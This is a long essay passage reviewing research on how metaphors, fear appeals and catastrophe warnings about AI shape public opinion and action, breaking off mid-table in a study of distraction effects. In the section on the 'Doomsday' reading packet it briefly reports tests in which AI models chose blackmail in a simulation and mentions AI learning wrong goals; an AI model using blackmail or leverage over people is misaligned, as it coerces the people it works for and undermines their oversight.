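Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 Californian students a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions had the same crime figures. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). Seventy-four per cent of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus.

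In a second experiment, run online, the reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was almost as wide, at 71 per cent against 54. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that differences of this size are larger than those between Democrats and Republicans. They are still modest in statistical terms. The published figures for the two experiments convert to correlations of between 0.16 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

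In a further experiment, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The difference disappeared (64 per cent against 65), so the word had to describe crime to have any influence. In another experiment, people chose one of four topics to investigate before giving advice. When the report called crime a beast, 40 per cent chose the police or the prisons, against 22 per cent when it called crime a virus. But when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, it made no reliable difference to their choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If they are right, a clock should matter more in a headline than in the closing paragraph.

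Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 3 per cent named it as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others named the crime figures. People might have been embarrassed to admit that a figure of speech had swayed them, so in their 2013 experiments Thibodeau and Boroditsky instead tested whether participants remembered the metaphor. They also let people choose from a list of policies, because a metaphor might change which policy people think of first without changing which one they think is best. The metaphor still made a difference, and it swayed people who could not remember it as much as those who could. Republicans were less swayed than Democrats or independents.

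Other researchers then failed to find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the earlier studies had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor pushed people towards enforcement, the virus metaphor pushed them away from it, or both. They added a version that called crime a "problem". They also noticed that the one-word version contained other metaphors. It said the city's "defense systems" had weakened and it needed to "regain its strength", which a reader could connect with either a beast or a virus. They wrote a second set of texts without these extra metaphors.

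They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to detect even a small effect about four times in five. People ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement measures. The average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem. The beast average was slightly lower than the virus average, whereas the theory predicts that it would be higher.

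Reading about crime did shift people's opinions, whichever version they read. In the two experiments where Steen and colleagues also asked for opinions beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. That shift may be partly an artefact, because the first question was about crime in the country's top ten cities and the second was about one city where crime was rising fast, for which it is natural to recommend more police.

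The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied the following year in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They reported that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, so researchers needed up-to-date measures of which policies people regard as enforcement. Using new measures in two new experiments, they again found that the metaphor influenced people's choices. Their point about measurement is fair. In the 2013 study, 35 people had rated each policy from 0 (purely reform) to 100 (purely enforcement), and neighbourhood watch schemes scored 59. Steen and colleagues kept the earlier classification and counted the schemes as enforcement. If many of their participants thought of neighbourhood watches as community work, the misclassification could have hidden a small effect, but hardly a large one.

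The disputed effect may be real but small, and easily lost when the text, the questions or the public mood changes. Alarming metaphors about AI will probably have less effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky chose metaphors that suggest opposite remedies, since people hunt beasts and treat viruses, whereas a clock close to midnight suggests hurrying but not what to do.

### What Americans compare AI with

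People already have their own metaphors for AI when they read a warning about it. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They recruited about a thousand people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and matched the sample to the national population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that people seemed to have taken from ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors. These include AI as a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a "synthesizer", which covers answers such as a chef combining ingredients.

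The researchers used language models to score each metaphor for warmth (how friendly and well-meaning it made AI sound), competence and human likeness. Most people's metaphors implied that AI was warm and competent. During the study, the scores for warmth rose by 41 per cent and those for human likeness by 34 per cent. Much of the public therefore seems to have warmed to AI while prominent scientists and executives were warning of extinction.

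People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and to be readier to use it, while people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. The main metaphors and the three scores accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in trust and 18 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. That is a substantial link for a single open question, but Cheng and colleagues did not assign anyone a metaphor. An illustrator who thinks that AI companies have copied her work may well have distrusted AI before she called it a thief, and giving her a kinder metaphor would not necessarily change her mind.

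### Does it matter if people write that AI "thinks"?

Few people notice the most common AI metaphor, anthropomorphic language, which gives human abilities or traits to something that isn't human. Writers use it whenever they say that a model thinks, wants or decides. In a literature review titled *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that such descriptions influence how people understand AI systems and what roles people let them fill in society. Many critics share that view, but few researchers had tested it on readers.

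Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like descriptions of AI change people's views of it. Their participants were 815 Americans with no background in computer science, who answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. Four of the packets were neutral explanations assembled from published articles. Two covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each technology, the researchers wrote one version in human-like terms and one without them. For example, they wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, and that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Participants had to pass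 a nine-question reading test, so those who remained had at least taken in the text.

The questions covered who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The researchers analysed the answers using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. It can therefore provide evidence of no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot. The researchers treated a factor above 10 in either direction as strong evidence, one above 3 as moderate, and anything weaker as inconclusive.

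With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For the outcome about AI's effect on society, the data were about eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. The evidence was weaker for the language model packets alone, favouring no difference on seven outcomes and remaining inconclusive on the rest.

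The Bayes factors behind the "no difference" result depend on how big an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed that any effect would typically be up to about half a point on a five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from changing a few verbs. When they halved the assumed size, much of the evidence for no effect became inconclusive. On safety testing in the language model packets, for example, the factor dropped from 3.1 to 1.7. The study is good evidence that human-like wording doesn't greatly change people's views in one sitting, but it could have missed a shift of a tenth of a point.

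### The catastrophe packet

Hou and colleagues also included a fifth packet, called "Doomsday", to check that a reading session could change anyone's mind at all. It excerpted three real publications: an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The overview describes how a Soviet officer prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. It then suggests that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" and urges action "with the clock ticking".

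This packet did change people's views. The table shows average answers on five-point scales and, for comparison, the change among readers of the four neutral packets. The last column is an average calculated from the published results.

| View | Before the catastrophe packet | After it | Change | Average change after neutral packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
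| Safety testing works | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

The evidence for the first change is overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and the evidence for the second is strong, at 37. The data favoured no change in how much people blamed users or developers, or in the combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers. The packet therefore didn't make every opinion about AI more negative, which is some evidence against the idea that alarm spreads indiscriminately.

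The catastrophe packet had just 97 readers, and Hou and colleagues judged its effect only by comparing their answers before and after reading. They asked the same question about society both times, but changed the questions about testing. Before reading, people said how far testing could eliminate flaws, stop hacking and prevent harm to people. Afterwards, they said how far it could prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. If the second set of questions draws more pessimistic answers, confidence will seem to fall whatever people have read.

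The neutral packets help to rule this out, because their readers answered the same two sets of questions and became slightly more confident. Compared with the neutral packets, the catastrophe packet lowered readers' confidence in testing and their view of AI's effect on society by about half a point each.

The same comparison also suggests a different result for loss of control. The researchers found the evidence on this outcome inconclusive, and in the raw figures the catastrophe readers even seem slightly less worried after reading. But the statements people rated beforehand were mild, such as that AI can influence opinions, while those they rated afterwards included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but much less among the catastrophe readers, who ended up about 0.4 of a point more worried relative to the neutral readers. The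 researchers did not test this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but their before-and-after method may have missed one of the packet's main effects.

None of this shows that the nuclear comparison or the ticking clock changed readers' views. The packet also contained a famous scientist's regrets, an account of how AI systems can learn the wrong goals, and experiments on 16 AI models from several companies. Any of these might have persuaded a reader, and the experiments, unlike the clock, are evidence. Someone who loses confidence in AI after reading that models from different companies chose blackmail in a simulation may be responding sensibly. Hou and colleagues had no standard of accuracy to score the answers against, so they measured concern and opinion but could not tell whether anyone's understanding improved.

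They also asked participants to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. The catastrophe readers used more human-like terms the second time. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

### What one reading session cannot show

Hou and colleagues compare the two halves of their study and suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. In the crime experiments by Steen and colleagues, too, the subject of the report seemed to move people while the choice of metaphor did not. So what campaigners say about AI probably matters more than the image they attach to it. But neither study compared an alarming argument with the same argument minus its alarming metaphors. A simple experiment could do this by having one group read the catastrophe packet as it stands and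 another read it without the torpedo, the nuclear comparison and the clock. If both groups shifted by half a point, the symbols would have added nothing to the shift.

A single session cannot measure the effect of seeing the same metaphor every week for years. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects might build up over time, or matter because so many people read about AI. Cheng and colleagues recorded a rise in warm and human-like metaphors, but this is not clear evidence of such a build-up, because more people were also using chatbots during those months and the chatbots were getting better at conversation. To separate the effect of language from the effect of the products, researchers would have to vary the wording people see over several months, for instance by sending subscribers different versions of the same newsletter, and question them again some time afterwards.

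The early crime experiments suggest one way a metaphor's effect could build up. People who read a description of crime as a beast were more likely to want information about police and prisons, and reading it might have given them more reasons to favour enforcement. Similarly, someone who first thinks of AI as a bomb may click on the next article about war and skip the one about hiring software. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky observed only one such choice per person, in an experiment that took about six minutes.

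## Does frightening people move them to act?

People who read Hou and colleagues' catastrophe packet thought worse of AI and trusted safety testing less afterwards, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they would do anything about it. Krauss's defence of the Doomsday Clock depends on worried citizens pressing their governments. Frightened people may write to a politician, but they may also avoid the subject.

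A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to change what people think or do. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the early 1950s, mostly in messages about health. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American ninth-graders lectures about brushing their teeth. A highly threatening lecture that dwelt on oral cancer worked less well than a much milder one. *Appeal to fear in health care*, an overview of health campaigns that use fear, lists the defences that Janis and Feshbach identified. People may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget the message and play down the danger.

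### How fear can lead to action or denial

In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a model of when people act on a warning and when they defend themselves against it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, counts it among the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. Witte called it the extended parallel process model. It follows a person through these steps:

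1. She judges the threat: how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect her (susceptibility). If she thinks it trivial or remote, she loses interest and the message does nothing.
2. If the threat seems real, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy: whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If she believes both, she controls the danger by doing what the message recommends.
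4. If she doubts either, she controls her fear instead. She denies the danger, avoids the subject or resents whoever raised it.

A picture of a diseased lung may lead a smoker to call a helpline if she thinks that quitting would protect her and that she could manage it. If she has failed to quit five times, she may only look away. Fear drives both reactions, so a more frightening picture could make some smokers more likely to call and others more likely to look away. Someone who is controlling her fear may also seem calm, so a pollster could record low concern among some of the people whom a warning frightened most.

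A clock reading answers few of the questions in the model, as the table shows for the AI Safety Clock's latest setting.

| What a person judges | What "18 minutes to midnight" tells her |
|---|---|
| Severity | Midnight is a disaster for humanity |
| Susceptibility | The danger is close, but the reading gives no probability or date, and doesn't say how it would reach her |
| Response efficacy | Nothing |
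| Self-efficacy | Nothing |

The statements that accompany the clocks propose responses, mostly for governments. Anna, the baker, cannot act on a proposal for talks with China about AI in nuclear command. The Doomsday Clock's past moves away from midnight suggest that people can reduce the danger, but the AI Safety Clock has never moved back.

The model helps explain why Anna might either write to her member of parliament or decide that nothing she does will matter. The radio report supplied the threat, so her response depends on her own sense of efficacy. A neighbour who once helped save the local library by petitioning the council might hear the same report and start another petition.

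This flexibility also makes the model hard to test. A researcher can explain any result afterward by saying that efficacy must have been high in the people who acted and low in those who didn't. A fair test has to vary efficacy, or at least measure it, before people respond.

### Why two reviews of the research disagree

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the experiments, found that fear modestly increases a message's influence. It combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. On average, the frightened groups moved 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction the message recommended. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would score higher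 about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had made no difference.

Frightening messages worked better when they told people that they could do what was recommended or that doing it would help. They also worked better when they described the threat as both severe and likely to affect the audience, when they asked for a single act such as a vaccination instead of a lasting habit such as exercise, and when the audience included more women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no support for the idea, popular since the toothbrushing study, that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones, but only 21 samples included enough levels of fear to test it.

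In the review, messages that made people feel personally at risk influenced their intentions and behaviour, even without stressing how terrible the outcome would be. The review also partly supports a theory that messages stressing severity without personal risk change attitudes but not intentions or behaviour. A doomsday clock is closer to this second type, because it describes a terrible outcome for everyone but gives viewers little information about their own risk.

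Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found less encouraging results. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and only six qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (by 0.71). They blamed the inconsistent findings of earlier research largely on flawed methods.

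| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Peters, Ruiter and Kok |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies |
| Outcome | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | Behaviour only |
| Efficacy | Coders noted whether the message mentioned it | Experimenters varied it separately from threat |
| Fear appeals with little or no efficacy | Weaker effect, but no backfire | No effect |

Part of the disagreement could come from which outcome researchers measured, because it is easier to get people to intend to exercise than to get them to do it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reports the same pattern across 54 articles, in which fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and the frightening version of its flipchart made no difference to how many had a tetanus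 jab. But the choice of outcome cannot explain all of the disagreement, since Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed behaviour separately and got results consistent with their overall average.

The bigger difference is probably what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement. But people don't necessarily feel helpless when that statement is missing. A leaflet about car crashes may not explain how to fasten a seat belt, but every reader already knows how and probably believes that belts work. The experiments in the smaller review were designed to contrast high and low efficacy, so they are a better test of what happens when people doubt the response.

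The smaller review is also much less precise. With only six studies, it could easily have missed a modest effect of threat at low efficacy, so "no effect" may mean a small effect in either direction. The 0.29 in the larger review doesn't measure the effect of fear alone, because in studies where the comparison group saw no message, the frightened group also received information and advice, which could have influenced them too.

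The two reviews are compatible if fear prompts people to act when they already have a response they trust and does little when they don't. Warnings about AI would then be less likely to work, because most people know what to do about smoking or seat belts but hardly anyone knows how to respond to uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. The six small experiments may therefore be a better guide to an AI clock than the 248 samples, even though they are weaker evidence overall.

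Specialists still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that Gerjo Kok and colleagues drew at least seven published comments when they argued in a paper that such appeals work only in very rare cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American group that campaigns against drug abuse, considers them ineffective.

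### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because nobody can prevent it alone. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole studied climate imagery in Britain through interviews, group discussions and picture-sorting exercises. In their 2009 article "Fear Won't Do It", they reported that images of disaster caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also left many feeling helpless. Pictures of ordinary measures, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more able to act but seemed less important. The work helps show how people talk about frightening images, but its samples were small and it did not record what people did afterwards.

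In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested a more specific danger, that dire messages make some people doubt the science. They reasoned that many people believe the world is fair, and that the idea of innocent children suffering from climate change threatens this belief. In one experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read a news article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the catastrophic ending, but not after the hopeful one. In a second experiment, 45 volunteers watched alarming climate videos. Those first prompted to think of the world as just ended up more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

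With so few people, either result could have come from chance or from something particular about the sample. A much larger trial has since tested gloomy messages on several outcomes. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. In one exercise, people read a text in the style of "doom and gloom" journalism, with matching pictures. They read that if they feared only for polar bears and melting glaciers, they had barely begun to grasp the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime.

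The trial measured four outcomes. People rated how strongly they believed in climate change and its dangers, and how strongly they supported nine policies, such as carbon taxes and more public transport. They said whether they would share a social media post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a tedious task in which each page they finished paid for one real tree, up to eight. Each page showed 60 numbers, and they had to find all those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could stop whenever they liked.

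The gloomy text increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other exercise, and the increase extended to people who doubted climate change. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and tree planting was the only outcome that took real effort. The text also lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was low to moderate. A campaigner who judged the 11 messages by shares would still have chosen this one.

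The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may simply have run out of patience by the time they reached the numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five exercises increased planting. The gloomy text was not among them, but some of the five were also bleak, including one that told people climate change threatened their national way of life. The researchers also suggest that vivid descriptions of consequences may make planting a tree seem futile, as Witte's model would predict, but they did not measure efficacy in a way that could separate this from impatience.

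In every group, people who were willing to share the post tended to plant more trees than those who weren't, so there is no sign that sharing made people feel they had already done their part. The trial also offers little support for a general version of Feinberg and Willer's fear, since none of the exercises lowered average belief in climate change. It isn't a failed replication, though, because it used a different text and didn't sort people by their belief in a just world.

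Another of the exercises is more relevant to AI rules than tree planting. It described successful collective action, including the restoration of the ozone layer and protests that led governors in the American Midwest to build a charging network for electric cars. It raised support for climate policies among people who already believed moderately or strongly in climate change, and strengthened belief even among sceptics. The gains were small, as they were throughout the trial. The exercise that raised policy support most, writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later, added an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

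In a linked study of the American participants, behavioural scientists predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Campaigners should therefore be cautious about trusting their own certainty that a frightening image will make people act, or will paralyse them.

### What *The Day After* changed

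In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Officials, campaigners, therapists and teachers all expected it to have a large effect. The date was known in advance, so dozens of research teams questioned people before and after the broadcast. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed their work along with four decades of surveys. This research is some of the closest evidence on the effect of a doomsday symbol, because only governments could remove the danger.

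Before the film, most Americans already had a bleak picture of nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that a sample in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third on average, and a sample in Chicago put it at a half. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their chances of survival as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it. Fiske compares them to a friend of hers with cancer, who knew she had a one-in-three chance of dying and went on with her normal life because she believed nothing she did could change the odds.

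The film made people think about nuclear war more, but only for a few weeks. The increase was just as clear among people who had not watched it, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film itself. People also became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food and the chance of rebuilding the country. Some felt more worried, and both viewers and non-viewers reported feeling more hopeless.

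Study after study found that the film did not change people's views on arms control or defence spending. It also did not change how likely they thought nuclear war was, or how much influence they believed they had over it. It did not prompt large numbers of letters to Congress or the White House, though some people rang a free anti-nuclear telephone number or contacted campaign groups, mainly to ask for information. In 1970, a study of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had similarly found that it made viewers more anxious but did not change their policy preferences.

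Krauss hoped that popular symbols would make people want to learn, and the telephone calls give that hope some support. In the American evidence, attention and concern rose, but the pressure on governments that he hoped would follow hardly increased. The film had little room to raise support for a freeze on nuclear weapons, since 77 per cent of Americans already backed one if the Soviet Union joined in, but that cannot explain why so few of these supporters acted. The film also didn't cover policy or what citizens could achieve, so the studies don't show what effect a frightening film that covered them might have had.

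Fiske also looked at the small minority who did act. Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war often, pictured it in detail, and believed that citizens working together could prevent it, although they didn't expect to survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could live through it. Both groups took the danger seriously and acted on the part of it they thought they could control. This fits Witte's model well, but the surveys cannot show whether the belief or the action came first. Joining a campaign may make people feel more effective, especially if it introduces them to others who share their view.

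### Sandman and Valenti's advice to the peace movement

In January 1986 the Bulletin itself published an argument against frightening people, *Scared stiff*, by the communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti. They were addressing anti-nuclear campaigners who gave what insiders called the "bombing run", a speech describing what a nuclear warhead would do to the audience's town. Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor, had made the speech famous, and thousands of activists traced their involvement to hearing her. But the head of Caldicott's own organisation said the speech's time had passed. She had realised this one evening when someone interrupted it to say that they knew all that and wanted to know what they could do.

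Sandman and Valenti accepted that stronger fear appeals had worked better in most experiments. But they objected that those experiments tried to rouse people who cared too little, such as students who hadn't thought about tetanus. In their view, most Americans were already so afraid of nuclear war that they had numbed themselves to it. Graphic images of house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, but they are useless to a person whose house is burning. If that person denies there is a fire, more talk of danger will only deepen the denial. They wagered that the speeches energised committed activists and woke up the indifferent, but made everyone else more numb.

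They recommended anger, love, hope and action instead. Anger directs attention outwards, at the people responsible. Love gives people someone to protect. Hope requires a goal that seems achievable, such as the nuclear freeze, which attracted millions of new activists in 1982. Action should start small, because people often come to care about a cause after doing something for it. Petitioners had noticed that people were more willing to read a leaflet after signing the petition.

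The claim about numbness is the weakest part of the argument. Most adults surveyed reported little fear, which could mean that they had suppressed it or that they didn't have much. Sandman and Valenti offered no way to tell which, and they admitted that researchers couldn't ethically test fear appeals on terrified people. Fiske's evidence can be explained without hidden terror, because people who rarely think about a danger and don't believe they can affect it have enough reason to do nothing. The advice to offer achievable steps is sound whether or not people are numb, but the advice to stop describing the danger depends on the numbness being real.

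The difference matters even more for AI. In 1986 almost every American adult knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Many people have no comparable picture of an AI catastrophe, or doubt that one is possible, so they are more like Sandman and Valenti's indifferent audience than their terrified one. A frightening message might still help them get past the first step of Witte's model, but it would be a poor choice for worried computer science students.

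### When nobody can act alone

The actions recommended in the health experiments are mostly ones a person can take alone. Someone who gets vaccinated gains protection whatever her neighbours or parliament do. If Anna wants a law on AI, she can write a letter in half an hour, so her self-efficacy should be high. Her doubts will be about whether the letter helps, since enough other people have to write, politicians have to listen, and the resulting law has to make AI safer.

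Suppose Anna thinks there is a one in two chance that enough people will join in, a one in five chance that politicians will then pass a law, and a one in two chance that the law will work. The chance of all three is then 5 per cent, and her single letter would account for only a tiny part of that. A campaign can raise the figure by frightening more people into joining, but fear alone may not get them to write if each of them makes the same calculation. Telling Anna that 40,000 people have already written, or that a similar campaign changed a law last year, addresses her doubts directly. The climate exercise about successful protests worked this way. By contrast, a focus on individual responsibility can fail even when the response is simple. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their personal carbon footprint did not change their behaviour,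 although the World Wildlife Fund and the US Environmental Protection Agency both promote this tactic.

Fear may also work better for prompting political action than for changing health behaviour. A smoker has to resist cigarettes every day, but a voter can help to change a law with a few one-off acts, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found fear appeals more effective for one-off acts than for repeated ones. A movement also doesn't need everyone to take part. If a warning turned one person in a hundred into a committed organiser and left the rest unmoved, that organiser could matter a great deal, but an experiment that measured average behaviour might find no effect. The studies of *The Day After* would have had trouble detecting such a person.

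Most of this evidence therefore supports only a prediction about AI. A clock reading or an extinction slogan should attract attention, raise some concern and spread easily online, but produce little action unless people also learn of a response they believe in. A direct test would show one group the clock reading alone, a second group the reading with a specific request and evidence that such requests work, and a third group the request without the clock, then count how many people in each group wrote to a politician. One experiment has compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI, but a person can feel hopeful without believing that her own actions would help, for example because she expects other people to solve the problem.

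Warnings about AI can't offer a remedy as confidently as most health warnings can. Health campaigners know that stopping smoking lowers the risk of lung cancer, but nobody knows how much any particular AI law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A campaigner could get Anna to write more letters by promising that a bill will keep her family safe, but she would then have a false belief about the remedy as well as the clock. The campaigner could honestly tell her that the bill requires companies to report dangerous failures, that supporters expect this to help regulators act sooner, and that her member of parliament has not yet decided how to vote.

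## Do warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms?

A warning about AI catastrophe that succeeds in worrying people could still do damage if it draws their worry away from present harms. Suppose the software Anna's bank uses to assess loans rejects her application for a second oven, and nobody at the branch can explain why. She might have complained to the regulator, but after hearing about the AI clock she spends her evenings reading about runaway machines, and the loan comes to seem trivial. The distraction hypothesis is that many people respond this way.

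Critics were claiming that warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms within weeks of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that month that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. In June, Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

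*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two main complaints in the editorial. One is that the doomsday story encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In a paper that prompted the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists also blame the reporters who invite such predictions.

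These critics group together what individuals worry about, what newspapers print, and where governments put their time and money. A person can hold two worries more easily than a front page can carry two lead stories, so warnings of catastrophe could crowd out present harms for editors or lawmakers even if they don't for readers.

### Price's reply to Nature

Price and Connelly objected to the editorial within weeks, in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). The philosopher Huw Price then developed the argument alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Its title is a slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

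Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price says that with AI, eight billion lives may be at stake instead of seven. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept.

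For example, a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people corresponds to 800,000 deaths on average. A government that considered such a catastrophe very unlikely would still have good reason to spend money on preventing it.

The rule also puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of an emergency room, which treats many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be a much worse mistake. In his view, Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be sure enough that the scientists warning about AI were wrong.

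Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has good data on the probability of an AI catastrophe. He replies that NASA had no large trials to rely on either, and that decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that the rule would let anyone demand attention for an absurd threat by making it big enough. He accepts this in general but says that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

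This is a good answer to anyone who wants talk of AI catastrophe to stop. But it doesn't settle whether that talk distracts people, because a danger can deserve attention and still draw it away from other things. The rule also gives no measure of how much attention is enough. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk and would waste less by treating them together. Brauner and Chan (2023) also argued for discussing both in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Researchers can test whether people are able to do so.

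### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their predictions before each study, 69 in total, so they couldn't change them to fit the results.

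One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with the article's opening lines. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

People then judged AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure the researchers call "capability". The researchers realised that this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they used all three measures.

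The table compares readers of the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Anyone who tests dozens of predictions will get some low p-values by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
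|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
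| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

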